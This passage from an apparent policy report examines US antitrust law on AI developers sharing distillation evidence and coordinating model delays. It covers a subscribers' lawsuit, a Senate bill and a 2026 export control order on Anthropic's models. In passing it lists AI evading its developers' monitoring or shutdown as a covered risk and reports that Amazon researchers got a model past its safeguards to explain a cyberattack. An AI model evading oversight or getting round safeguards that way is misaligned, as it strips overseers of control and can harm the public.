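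**Refusing service together.** In *Fashion Originators' Guild v. Federal Trade Commission* (1941), dress designers who regarded copying as theft had agreed not to sell to shops that also stocked copies of their designs. The Supreme Court held that the boycott was illegal even if the copying was too. Developers that jointly cut off a reseller for supplying distillers would be acting very similarly.

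The law has softened since then. Under *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), courts mostly condemn a boycott outright only when the companies behind it have market power or control something others need to compete. The leading AI developers together might well fit that description. They could argue that reselling access obtained through fraud is not legitimate competition. That argument would not cover a lawful service such as OpenRouter, which sends each customer's query to whichever model offers the best price or performance. Cutting it off would weaken price competition among the developers themselves. The developers can avoid this problem if each bans resellers independently.

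**Delaying a model together.** Felstead examines a proposal under which developers pause work when a model shows dangerous capabilities in testing, and grades four versions of it:

- If each developer pauses without any commitment to the others, there is little risk, because there is no agreement.
- If developers sign a contract to pause, a court may well condemn it outright as an output restriction.
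- If each signs a separate contract with the same outside auditor, the risk remains, because one company's failed test stops another company's work. Independent and objective tests might persuade a court to apply the rule of reason.
- If a law requires the pause, obeying it does not violate antitrust law.

The Justice Department has challenged an agreement about the pace of innovation before. In 1969 it sued the main American carmakers for conspiring to delay pollution-control devices, and they settled by accepting a ban on such agreements. Unlike the carmakers, AI developers would be delaying a product they consider dangerous rather than one that improves public health, but after *Professional Engineers* that difference may not help them much.

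Developers may still lobby together for a law that makes everyone pause. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), the Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act does not forbid competitors from jointly seeking legislation, even legislation that would hurt their rivals.

### The subscribers' suit

Customers have already sued over an alleged joint slowdown. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to slow down together. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind responded favourably in public the same day, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Six days after the essay, four people who pay for Claude, ChatGPT, Grok or Gemini sued all four companies in federal court in northern California, seeking to represent paying subscribers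 nationwide. They argue that an agreed slowdown makes their subscriptions less valuable, and they seek triple damages and a court order against the agreement.

*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) notes that the complaint relies on public statements and press reports, with no leaked documents, and does not accuse the companies of inventing the safety concerns. Amodei wrote that some safety discussions would need a narrow antitrust waiver from the government. Two days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company did not intend to wait for one. OpenAI's policy chief then confirmed that it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs present Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking an antitrust risk. If courts accept that reasoning, companies will have a reason not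 to ask publicly what the law allows.

*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down by itself, so their hardest task is to prove an agreement. *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939) helps them. A cinema operator had sent eight film distributors the same letter, naming all eight as recipients and asking each for the same restrictions. The Supreme Court held that competitors who knowingly accept such an invitation can form a conspiracy without discussing it. But the distributors had carried out the plan. A company can praise an essay about slowing down without promising to slow down, and the weeks of talks may have concerned testing or security instead.

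The plaintiffs must also show that the alleged agreement harmed them or threatens to, which is difficult so soon after it supposedly began. Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed* reports that in a different antitrust case brought by subscribers, a federal judge in California dismissed an antitrust claim that Microsoft had undermined OpenAI by making it use only Microsoft's cloud. But the judge refused to send the case to arbitration.

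The slowdown suit is at an early stage, and the court does not appear to have ruled on its merits by early December 2026.

### The legal cover that already exists

Companies had similar worries about sharing information on computer attacks. In April 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said in a joint statement that properly designed sharing should not raise antitrust concerns, because the information was technical and did not involve matters such as pricing. CNAS wants the agencies to apply the same reasoning to sharing information about distillation. A new statement would reassure developers about the two agencies, but private plaintiffs and state governments could still sue.

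Congress went further in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Under the act, companies do not violate antitrust law when, for cybersecurity purposes, they exchange "cyber threat indicators" or help each other counter a threat. A distiller that uses false accounts to get around a geographic block may be such a threat, because it defeats a security control. But the act excludes conduct that only breaks a consumer service's terms, and it states that it does not permit boycotts or exchanges of customer lists. It could therefore protect some sharing of account indicators, but it probably does not protect sharing a list of resellers, and it does not protect a joint refusal or delay.

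The 2015 act is also temporary. Congress let it lapse on 1 October 2025, revived it that November and later extended it to 30 September 2026. A company can rely on it after that date only if Congress has renewed it again.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act limits damages for companies that notify the Justice Department and the FTC of a joint research venture within 90 days of agreeing to it. If they later lose an antitrust suit over the venture, they owe only the plaintiff's actual loss, which would be $120 million instead of $360 million in the earlier example. Courts must also apply the rule of reason to the venture. The act would suit a lasting project, such as building shared safety tests, but Just Security objects that researchers facing an urgent risk often cannot draw up a formal contract first. The act also would not protect a general promise to stop research outside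 the venture, so it does little for a joint delay.

Companies can instead describe a plan to the Justice Department or the FTC and ask whether the agency would challenge it. In 2000 the Justice Department cleared a plan by the Electric Power Research Institute for energy companies to exchange information about cyber threats. These answers often take months, according to Just Security, but the agencies can work faster. In 2020 they promised to answer requests related to Covid-19 within seven days. The agencies' answers do not stop private lawsuits.

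Section 708 of the Defense Production Act of 1950 offers stronger protection. It lets the President sponsor a voluntary agreement among competitors to meet a threat to national defence. Companies that follow the agreement have a defence against antitrust suits, including private ones. The government supervises the meetings, and the Attorney General must find that no agreement less harmful to competition would achieve the purpose. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power in August 2020 to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment.

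An agreement against distillation would fit the Trump administration's April promise to help developers coordinate. An agreement to delay models would be less likely to win the administration's support, because Trump rejected the September calls for regulation, as Fortune reports.

The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. The withdrawal adds to the uncertainty, although the guidelines would have given the largest developers little protection. Their general safe harbour covered only companies that together held no more than 20% of a market, and it excluded agreements that courts condemn outright. The agencies have asked for public comments on a replacement. Just Security reported in the summer of 2026 that the agencies had issued no guidance on AI security.

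Many antitrust experts would prefer guidance to an exemption. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked a panel whether AI companies need special protection to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. Most of the replies, published on 17 November, opposed a statutory exemption but saw value in guidance from the agencies. One expert wanted faster review letters and warned that industries have often used safety to justify standards that harm competition. Another cited *Professional Engineers* to argue that officials should not weigh safety against competition, and preferred guidance because agencies can amend it more easily than Congress can amend a statute. A third said the major developers had shown that they lack the incentive to make frontier AI safe, and wanted the government to regulate it in advance.

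The Chamber asked its experts only about slowing or coordinating releases, which is the hardest case, so their answers are less informative about a narrow exemption for sharing evidence of fraud.

### Whether antitrust fear is what stops cooperation

The best evidence that antitrust law deters cooperation is testimony from Chris Meserole, director of the Frontier Model Forum. He said antitrust concerns had made members cautious even about discussing ways to spot distillation, and that they had not discussed countermeasures at all. Just Security adds that employees of leading developers often say the same in private. Anthropic asked for official guidance on safety cooperation as early as 2024. These companies have a reason to emphasise the problem because they would benefit from an exemption, but their lawyers' caution is plausible given the penalties.

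Developers have nevertheless cooperated without an exemption. The Forum announced an information-sharing agreement among its members in March 2025, although it has published few details. Later that year, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran safety tests on the other's public models. In 2026 both companies held weeks of talks with Google DeepMind, while the pace of development was under open discussion. Companies willing to risk such talks could presumably exchange details of false accounts, which is much safer. But the subscribers' suit followed so quickly that lawyers may now be more cautious about all joint work.

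Rivalry explains some of the gaps better than antitrust law does, and an antitrust exemption would not make rivals trust each other. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, does not belong to the Forum, and its predecessor xAI sued OpenAI twice in 2025. The trade secret suit failed in June 2026. The other suit accuses OpenAI and Apple of conspiring to limit competition in AI, and a judge refused to dismiss it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Apple Lose Bid to Toss Musk xAI Suit Over Competition* (2025).

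Contracts can also limit what companies share. Amazon promises its cloud customers that it will not share their prompts or the models' answers with the companies that make the models. CNAS says this promise may prevent a developer from detecting distillation carried out through Amazon's cloud. Amazon and Anthropic both belong to the Forum, but an antitrust exemption would not by itself release Amazon from the promise.

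Fear of antitrust liability probably does reduce cooperation, especially on joint countermeasures, but it is only one of several causes. A new statement from the Justice Department and the FTC, modelled on their 2014 statement, would be an easy way to find out how much it matters. If the agencies cleared developers to share account indicators and developers still shared very few, the main obstacle would more likely be rivalry, contracts, privacy law or the remaining threat of private lawsuits.

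## The bill to exempt security cooperation from antitrust law

The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, would create two exemptions from antitrust law. The first would let companies share information about AI security and help each other with it, which the law probably already allows in most cases. The second would let them agree to delay or limit AI systems, which courts would probably condemn outright today. The safeguards on these delays are weaker than the sponsors' summaries suggest.

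### The risks that the bill covers

Both exemptions apply only to a "covered artificial intelligence security risk". The bill defines this as the potential for any of the following, at any stage from development to release:

1. China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or an organisation that one of them owns, controls or directs, steals, distils, weaponises, trains, develops or deploys AI in a way that significantly threatens national security.
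2. AI substantially helps someone develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon.
3. AI disrupts critical infrastructure, or makes its operators lose control of it, with a likely significant impact on security or on public health and safety.
4. AI substantially reduces the ability of the people responsible for it to monitor it, restrict it or shut it down.
5. AI improves itself or other AI in a way that creates a substantial risk of one of the harms above.
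6. AI is vulnerable to unauthorised access that creates a substantial risk of one of the harms above, or that benefits one of the four countries or an organisation it controls.

The definition requires only the potential for harm, so companies do not have to wait for harm to occur. It applies to AI of any size and covers problems with no foreign connection, such as a model that evades its developer's controls.

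The wording on foreign threats may not fit a private Chinese developer such as Moonshot. American security agencies think the Chinese government probably knew about the distillation campaigns, but that does not mean it directed them. American developers could instead rely on the last item in the list, because the bill's definition of unauthorised access includes "systematic querying or automated extraction" meant to copy a model's capabilities. A copy that could substantially help someone build a cyber weapon would be a covered risk regardless of who made it, but a copy that only took customers away from an American developer would not.

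### What companies could do, and what they would have to prove

The sharing exemption would let two or more organisations exchange information or assistance related to a covered risk. Assistance includes software, hardware, data and staff, so one developer could lend engineers or chips to another for safety tests.

Under the delay exemption, companies could agree to delay or limit the release, deployment, use, development, training, testing or evaluation of AI. Before the restriction began, they would have to send written notice to the Assistant Attorney General who runs the Justice Department's Antitrust Division. The notice would have to detail the specific risk and the scope of the restriction. The companies would not need the department's approval or have to wait for a reply.

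The bill uses a definition from the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 to determine who can use the exemptions. It includes companies, non-profit groups, and state and local governments, but excludes foreign governments and the bodies they direct and control. A French developer could therefore take part, and so could a cloud provider that trains no models of its own.

The participants must act in good faith and for an "exclusive purpose", which means that no more than an insubstantial part of the action may serve other purposes. A participant that is sued must prove both points by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that each is more likely true than not. This is an affirmative defence, which a judge can seldom accept before the two sides have exchanged evidence, so a company that did nothing wrong could still face an expensive lawsuit. The 2015 act offers more protection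 here because it requires courts to promptly dismiss suits over protected sharing.

Any company that receives information or assistance must use it for security and have "reasonable internal controls" on other uses. A recipient that fails to do so loses its exemption, but a company that sent the information in good faith keeps its exemption.

The Attorney General could ask a court for an injunction to stop the companies' conduct. The exemptions would not prevent an injunction if the companies failed to prove their good faith and purpose, or if the government showed that their conduct was reasonably likely to increase the covered risks overall. The government could not stop a good-faith delay just by showing that it greatly harmed competition.

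### Sharing hashed prompts

The sharing exemption would probably protect Anthropic, Google and OpenAI if they exchanged hashed prompts from accounts they suspected of distilling their models. They wouldn't have to know who controls the accounts, because the bill covers efforts to identify and investigate a risk as well as to stop one. But they would need some reason to connect the accounts to a covered risk, such as a large number of prompts aimed at hacking skills.

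Each company would have to keep the codes away from employees who could use them to compete. If Google's sales team used the exchange to find out which of its customers also used Claude, Google would lose its protection.

The bill's text would require companies to notify the Justice Department only about delays and other limits on AI. But according to the sponsors' one-page summary, *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (Office of Senator Adam Schiff), companies must give notice "before any coordinated action". The exemption would leave privacy law unchanged.

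### Cutting off a reseller

If the three companies learned from the exchange that one reseller had opened most of the accounts, they could share their evidence about it. But the sharing exemption would not protect an agreement to stop serving the reseller, because the bill states that the exemption does not permit "boycotting".

The companies might then send a notice to the Justice Department and rely on the delay exemption. That exemption allows them to limit the use of their models, and refusing to serve a reseller is one way to do that. The bill's ban on price-fixing, dividing up markets, monopolising, boycotts and exchanges of price or cost information also applies only to the sharing exemption. When Congress puts a restriction in one part of a law and leaves it out of another, courts usually assume that it did so on purpose.

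The reseller would reply that courts read antitrust exemptions narrowly, and that the ban on boycotts would have little effect if companies could avoid it by sending a letter. It could also cite the sponsors' summary, which lists boycotts among the conduct that stays illegal. The text slightly favours the developers, but they would be unwise to rely on it when each can ban the reseller on its own.

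The developers would find it much harder to defend an agreement to cut off a lawful service that helps customers find the cheapest model, because they would struggle to prove that security was their only purpose.

### Postponing a release

Suppose three developers have each trained a model that is much better than earlier ones at finding flaws in software. They agree to hold back public release for 90 days and meanwhile give access to the companies that maintain browsers and operating systems, so they can fix the flaws first. The delay exemption best fits this kind of agreement, because the models could help someone build a cyber weapon and the agreement limits their release.

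The developers could start the delay on the same day they send their notice, whereas companies planning a large merger usually have to wait 30 days after notifying the government. The bill sets no maximum length for a delay. If the notice specified 90 days and the developers continued for a year without sending another, they would lose their protection, but they could have specified a year in the first notice.

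*Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026) describes this exemption as covering delays or limits on "the deployment of high-risk AI models". The bill's text is broader. It also covers limits on training and research, and it does not require the model to be high-risk. Developers could try to use the exemption for an industry-wide slowdown like the one Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed in September, on the grounds that AI systems may soon improve themselves in dangerous ways. They would have to name a specific risk, and a general fear of racing might not be specific enough.

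The exemption would not help the developers in the subscribers' suit over that proposal. It protects only restrictions that begin after the companies have given notice, and there was no procedure for giving notice in September.

### A delay that also raises profits

Suppose the three developers sell 5 trillion tokens of output during those 90 days at $50 per million, and the new models would have lowered the price to $40. They earn an extra $50 million because of the delay. If the exemption fails, their customers could claim three times that amount, or $150 million.

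The extra profit would not defeat the exemption by itself, because the exemption depends on the purpose of the delay, not its effects. But executives' emails about protecting revenue would be damaging evidence, and so would a delay that lasted longer than the security work. If the software companies needed only 60 days of a 90-day delay to fix the flaws, and the developers spent the other 30 selling subscriptions to their old models, a third of the delay would have served another purpose, and courts are unlikely to consider that insubstantial.

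Mixed motives would be harder to judge. The bill's standard is how much of the "relevant action" served other purposes, but a single decision made for both safety and profit has no separate parts to measure. One reasonable test is whether the companies would have agreed to the same delay if it had cost them money.

The developers could not legally prove their good faith by jointly promising to keep prices down. In *Arizona v. Maricopa County Medical Society* (1982), the Supreme Court held that an agreement among competitors on maximum prices is also illegal price-fixing. The delay exemption covers limits on AI, not agreements on what to charge for it, so each developer would have to set its own prices during the delay.

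### State antitrust law

A federal exemption would be of limited use if customers could bring the same suit under state law. The bill again borrows from the 2015 act, whose definition of antitrust laws includes state laws only if they are "consistent" with federal antitrust law. A plaintiff could argue that any stricter state law is inconsistent and therefore falls outside the exemption.

The sponsors tried to prevent this by adding that the laws are consistent "to the extent they do not conflict". A state law can go further than federal law without conflicting with it. For example, many states let people sue over an illegal agreement even if they bought the product through a retailer, which federal law generally does not allow. The Supreme Court held in *California v. ARC America* (1989) that such state laws do not conflict with federal antitrust law, so the exemption should cover suits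 under them.

The definition of "antitrust laws" could still, oddly, leave out a state ban on all joint delays of AI, whatever their purpose, because such a ban would conflict with federal law. The exemption would then not cover it, and developers would have to rely on the general rule that federal law overrides state laws that obstruct it. They would probably win, but the bill could state explicitly that it overrides such bans.

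The bill covers only antitrust law. Customers could still sue over a delay under consumer protection law or their contracts, and the European Union could investigate the delay under its own competition rules.

### From the June amendment to the December defence bill

Representative Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, first tried to attach an exemption to the House's annual defence bill in June 2026. Latta's proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), resembles the July bill but gave the government more power over delays:

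| | June amendment | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| What it protects in a delay | Exchanging information or assistance to coordinate the delay | Coordinating or agreeing on the delay itself |
| Who receives the notice | The Attorney General and the FTC | The head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division |
| Who can seek an injunction under it | Either agency | The Attorney General |
| What removes protection from an injunction | Either agency decides that the companies are acting in bad faith or "unreasonably engaging in anticompetitive acts" | The companies fail to prove their purpose, or the government shows that they are likely to increase the risks |
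| Distillation | Covered as a form of unauthorised access | Also named among the foreign threats |

Under the June text, a plaintiff could have argued that the exemption protected the talks about a delay but not the resulting agreement. The July bill removed that doubt. It also removed the government's power to act against an honest delay because of its effect on competition. Together, these changes make the bill more useful to developers and riskier for their customers.

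Some of the other changes narrowed the bill. For example, the June amendment counted a disruption of infrastructure that harmed "national economic security", but the July bill does not.

Senators Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, filed a similar amendment to the Senate's defence bill on 13 July. That version had already dropped the notice to the FTC. According to the Congressional Record's *Senate Resolution 801* (2026), the Senate ordered the amendment "to lie on the table", meaning senators had not voted on it but could take it up later.

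Schiff and Banks introduced the separate bill, S. 5105, ten days later. The same day, Latta and George Whitesides, a California Democrat, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), H.R. 9914, in the U.S. House of Representatives with seven other members from both parties. The House bill went to the House Judiciary Committee.

The sponsors also kept working on the defence bill. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported in September that senators had secured a narrow exemption in it earlier in the year. There does not appear to be public confirmation of whether that exemption survived, and the Senate Armed Services Committee did not mention it when it announced the final text on 8 December. The two amendments would have put the exemption in Title X or Title XVII, but negotiators could also have moved it,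 perhaps to the division called "Other Matters" in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026).

If the exemption is not in the defence bill, its supporters have little time left to pass it. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then expires, so the sponsors would have to introduce theirs again.

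### The case for the bill

The sponsors present the bill mainly as a defence against China. Banks argues that American companies must be able to defend themselves together because China is trying to steal their technology. Latta focuses more on protecting hospitals, water systems and the electric grid.

The bill has support from groups that often disagree about AI. *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) includes praise from the conservative Heritage Foundation and from Encode AI, which campaigns for AI safety laws. Google is the only frontier developer that Schiff's office lists as endorsing the bill, although Anthropic and OpenAI have both urged the government to address the antitrust obstacles to security cooperation.

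Schnabel and Crane make the most detailed case for the bill in Just Security. Schnabel is president of the Law Reform Institute, which drafted a proposal on the subject in 2025 and advised the bill's sponsors. The two argue that researchers who find a dangerous flaw need to call their counterparts at other companies quickly. The researchers now have to ask lawyers first, who must analyse each case on its facts and have little reason to take a risk. Start-ups have smaller legal budgets, so they may not try at all.

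Their argument for the delay exemption partly concerns government testing. A recent executive order asked developers to give the government 30 days to review a new frontier model before release, and officials had reportedly considered 90. A developer that volunteered for 90 days alone would give its competitors a 60-day head start. If all the leading developers agreed on 90 days, none would fall behind, but the agreement might be an illegal restriction on output.

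They also want developers to be able to coordinate limited releases, in which only trusted partners get a new model at first. Anthropic and OpenAI have each done this independently. If several American companies have similar models, a distiller needs access to only one of them, so a limited release by one company may achieve little.

These examples show that some joint delays would be in the public interest, but not that companies should be able to begin one without approval. In the testing example, Congress could require the 90 days, and then the companies would need no exemption.

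### The risk of a cartel

Opponents suspect that developers want the exemption for commercial reasons. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request "a ruse" and proposes another way to structure safety talks until the federal government takes the lead. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that FTC Chair Andrew Ferguson has also questioned the companies' sincerity, because they ask for more safety regulation while seeking permission to agree among themselves to limit development.

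The two requests can be consistent. A company that sincerely wants regulation may expect Congress to take years to pass it and want a temporary arrangement in the meantime. But the Collaboration Act has no expiry date.

Schnabel and Crane answer the cartel objection by arguing that the bill's safeguards make abuse "highly unlikely". They cite the burden of proof, the advance notice and the government's power to seek an injunction. Gale Slater of American Compass, a conservative think tank, agrees that information sharing between rivals "can create competition risk" but thinks the exemption is well crafted to minimise that risk.

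These replies are convincing for sharing, because the bill expressly rules out exchanges of price and cost information and a company that lied about its purpose would still face triple damages. They are less convincing for delays, because a delay restricts competition even when everyone is honest. The government would also have no time to examine the plan before it started, and it could not object that the harm to customers was too great for a small gain in security.

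Congress could fix much of this while keeping the exemption. It could require a short waiting period except in emergencies, set a maximum length for each delay, and restore the June amendment's power to stop unreasonable harm to competition. It could also apply the list of forbidden conduct to both exemptions.

### Large and small developers

According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, the Trump administration has dismissed the industry's request for a broad exemption as "moat-digging", meaning that the largest companies want to make it harder for others to compete with them. The exemption Law360 describes would allow a coordinated slowdown. The Collaboration Act is limited to listed risks, but its delay exemption could also allow a slowdown.

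A joint delay does not have to hurt smaller developers. If the three leading developers hold back their new models for 90 days, everyone else has that time to catch up. Small companies could also use the exemptions. Schnabel and Crane note that these companies currently have fewer ways to cooperate than members of the Frontier Model Forum do.

The more serious danger is that the bill covers agreements to limit the "development" or "training" of AI in general, not just of the companies' own models. Several cloud providers could therefore agree not to rent chips to a start-up whose safety testing they considered inadequate, and notify the Justice Department that the start-up's model might help people build weapons. Some of those providers also sell competing models. The providers would have to prove that they acted only for security, but the start-up might run out of money before a court decided.

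Shared tests could have a similar effect. In its endorsement, Google welcomes the bill as a way to collaborate on "much-needed standards and benchmarks". Good common tests would help small developers that cannot afford to design their own. But if the largest companies wrote tests that only they could afford to run, customers might treat every other company's models as unsafe.

A simple amendment would remove the worst of these problems by limiting the delay exemption to models that the participating companies develop themselves. It would still allow all of Schnabel and Crane's examples.

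### Secrecy

The public would not see the notices that companies send to the Justice Department. The bill exempts the notices from freedom of information requests and gives officials no discretion to release them. It also does not require the department to report to Congress on how many delays companies have agreed to or how long those delays lasted.

Some of this secrecy is justified, since a notice might describe a weakness that nobody has fixed yet. But the bill could protect those details and still tell the public that an agreement exists. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which limits damages for joint research ventures, the government publishes the names of the companies and a general description of their project.

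Secrecy also weakens one of the bill's main safeguards. The bill preserves customers' right to sue over conduct that is not exempt, but customers who do not know about an agreement cannot challenge it. If customers did sue, the companies would probably have to show them the notice to prove that they had sent one.

The bill also lets officials use a notice only for the bill's provisions on injunctions. Read literally, this limit would stop the Antitrust Division from forwarding a warning about a dangerous model to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which could test the model.

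### Whether developers need the bill

OpenAI refused to wait for an antitrust waiver before holding safety talks with its rivals, which gives some support to the argument that developers can cooperate without new legislation. Most of the antitrust experts consulted by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce also preferred official guidance to an exemption. Sanctions on the Chinese developers, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has proposed in response to distillation, would not require an exemption for American companies.

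Schnabel and Crane welcome guidance as a first step but do not think it would be enough. They point out that Congress still found it necessary to pass the 2015 act 20 months after the agencies' reassuring statement on cybersecurity. They concede that the act may have changed little about what companies could legally do, and they see certainty as its main benefit.

The subscribers' suit supports them, because official guidance would not have prevented it. The suit also suggests that OpenAI's confidence may prove expensive. The Collaboration Act would not have stopped the plaintiffs from suing either. It would have given the companies a defence, but only if they had sent a notice first.

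Developers therefore need the delay exemption more than the sharing exemption. The sharing exemption would mainly reassure their lawyers and would pose little risk to customers, while the delay exemption would change much more. Congress could pass the sharing exemption nearly as written and add stronger safeguards to the delay exemption before enacting it.

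## When protection is written as national security law

The Collaboration Act would exempt cooperation only if it addresses a listed security risk. Like chip controls and most sanctions, the act therefore defines the harm as a threat to national security rather than a loss of property, competition or consumer safety. This framing makes it easier for the US government to act against Chinese developers, but in 2026 the government also used security laws twice against Anthropic, an American developer.

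### What the security label changes

In a property lawsuit, a judge or jury decides whether the defendant broke the law. Under most security statutes, the President or an agency decides, and the company can go to court only afterwards.

Courts give the government more leeway than usual on national security, because judges consider themselves poorly placed to assess foreign threats. The Export Control Reform Act limits their role further by exempting most BIS decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets people ask a court to overturn an agency's unreasonable decisions. In *Changji Esquel v. Raimondo* (2022), a textile company in Xinjiang tried to get off the Entity List. It had to show that officials had clearly exceeded their powers, not just judged badly, and the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the listing. Companies can still bring constitutional claims.

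The government can also keep more information secret. Officials can often show classified evidence to a judge without showing it to the company. Even unclassified procedures may stay private. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that the White House gave a handful of technology companies an outline of its framework for reviewing frontier models but did not publish the details. The non-profit Protect Democracy sued to obtain them.

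Agencies can act faster too, as BIS has shown with its overnight changes to the chip rules.

Finally, the label affects how a law can be defended under World Trade Organization (WTO) rules, which generally forbid members to restrict exports or discriminate between trading partners. The rules allow a country to do what it considers necessary for its "essential security interests", but only in certain situations, such as an emergency in international relations. Export controls on China depend on this exception. The United States maintains that each country may judge its own security needs. In 2019 a WTO panel ruled that panels can check whether an emergency exists, and in 2022 other panels rejected the security defence of American steel and aluminium tariffs. The United States appealed the 2022 rulings to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no judges, so they never became binding. A law that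 openly protected American developers' sales would have a much weaker defence.

### One harm under four kinds of law

Suppose a Chinese company uses false accounts to copy an American model's hacking skills, then publishes its own model. Congress could treat this as any of four problems:

| Kind of law | Who acts | What they must show | Typical remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property | The developer | The company took something the developer owned | Damages |
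| Competition | The developer or a trade agency | Unfair conduct injured an American business | An order to stop, or an import ban |
| Safety | A regulator | The model is dangerous, whoever made it | Testing, or limits on release |
| Security | The President or an agency | The company or its model threatens the country | Licence denials, blacklisting or sanctions |

A national security law lets officials single out a company because it is Chinese, without proving that it took anything from an American developer. A safety law would cover the company's model even if the company had invented every part of it, but it would also cover an American model with the same capabilities. A property law would compensate the developer even if the copy were harmless. Under a security law the developer receives no money, and officials may drop the matter when they want something else from Beijing, as they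 did with the approved blacklisting of DeepSeek.

### The case for the security framing

Security measures attract votes from both parties. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act and the bill against distillation with no votes against either. The security framing has also changed minds in the administration. Trump officials had spent months dismissing the national security risks of AI, but Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, describes a "remarkable shift" among them after Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, gives those risks as the reason for an AI testing bill he wrote with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal (Raw Story, *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous*, 2026).

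But safety bills can also win support from both parties. A Republican and a Democrat introduced the FRONTIER Act, the main AI safety bill in the House. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reports that Democrat Amy Klobuchar was working on a Senate bill with two Republicans, Ted Cruz and Majority Leader John Thune. So the security label helps a bill pass but may not be necessary.

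The stronger arguments concern what the government can do afterwards. A trade secret suit can take years, while BIS can stop a shipment the same day. Intelligence agencies may know who controls a front company or whether its customer is the Chinese army, which a developer could not learn through a lawsuit. The government can also pressure suppliers, banks and foreign data centres that a court judgment against the Chinese company would not bind.

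### The case against it

Almost any advanced technology can affect national security, so the national security label by itself places few limits on officials. They can use it in a commercial dispute or a disagreement over a contract, or to gain leverage in trade talks.

Weak review also leaves mistakes uncorrected. For example, the security agencies' advisory on distillation gave dates for the copying of some American models that were earlier than the models' release. A defendant in an ordinary lawsuit could question the agencies about this, but a company gets no hearing before it is put on the Entity List. Courts sometimes intervene. In 2021 a federal judge suspended the Pentagon's listing of the Chinese phone maker Xiaomi as a military company because the evidence was thin, and the Pentagon then removed Xiaomi from the list.

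American developers also have reason for concern because export controls bind the exporter. A control on American models applies first to the American company that makes them. That company has staff, offices and customers within the US government's reach, while a Chinese rival may have none.

### Eighteen days without Fable and Mythos

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 worldwide on 9 June 2026, with safeguards that blocked some questions about hacking and biology. Claude Mythos 5, available to fewer customers, was the same model with some safeguards removed. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that researchers at Amazon got Fable to explain how to carry out a cyberattack. Amazon is one of Anthropic's main investors but also makes competing models. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that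 Amazon executives and reviewers at the National Security Agency took their concerns to the government.

On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. The order cited national security but gave no details. Fortune (2026) reports that the department used its export control powers. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known use of those powers on a particular frontier model. The department appears to have imposed a licence requirement by letter, as it did with Nvidia's H20 chip in 2025.

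Anthropic responded by disabling both models for everyone. Separating users by nationality would have been very difficult because many reach a model indirectly. Greenberg Traurig points out that a company may have built the model into internal tools that its foreign staff use, or into software that sends it requests automatically. An American bank with one foreign programmer would have had to find and block every such connection.

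The public evidence for the order is weak. According to Anthropic, officials described a technique that amounted to asking Fable to read a particular program and fix its flaws. In a demonstration that Anthropic reviewed, the model found a few minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but more than 100 security researchers also objected that the ban was hampering defensive work.

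On 26 June the department let selected organisations use Mythos again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic had added safeguards that sent some hacking questions to an older model. In its letter, the department also relied on Anthropic's promises to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use, and work with the government on how to release current and future models. The department reserved the right to bring the controls back.

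Restricting access by nationality was a poor way to address this risk, since an American criminal could have used the same technique. A safety law could have required Anthropic to fix the flaw without taking the model away from the company's foreign engineers. The order worked quickly, and it would have been valuable if the flaw had been as serious as officials feared. But it also gave the government a say in Anthropic's future releases without approval from Congress. In the same month, Z.AI released the open-weight GLM-5.2.

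### Whether a model can be an export

A model's weights fit export law fairly well, because sending them abroad resembles sending a chip's design files. The diffusion rule of January 2025, since repealed, classified the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations as controlled technology, under code 4E091. Exporters would have needed a licence for nearly every destination, with exceptions for companies based in the United States and close allies.

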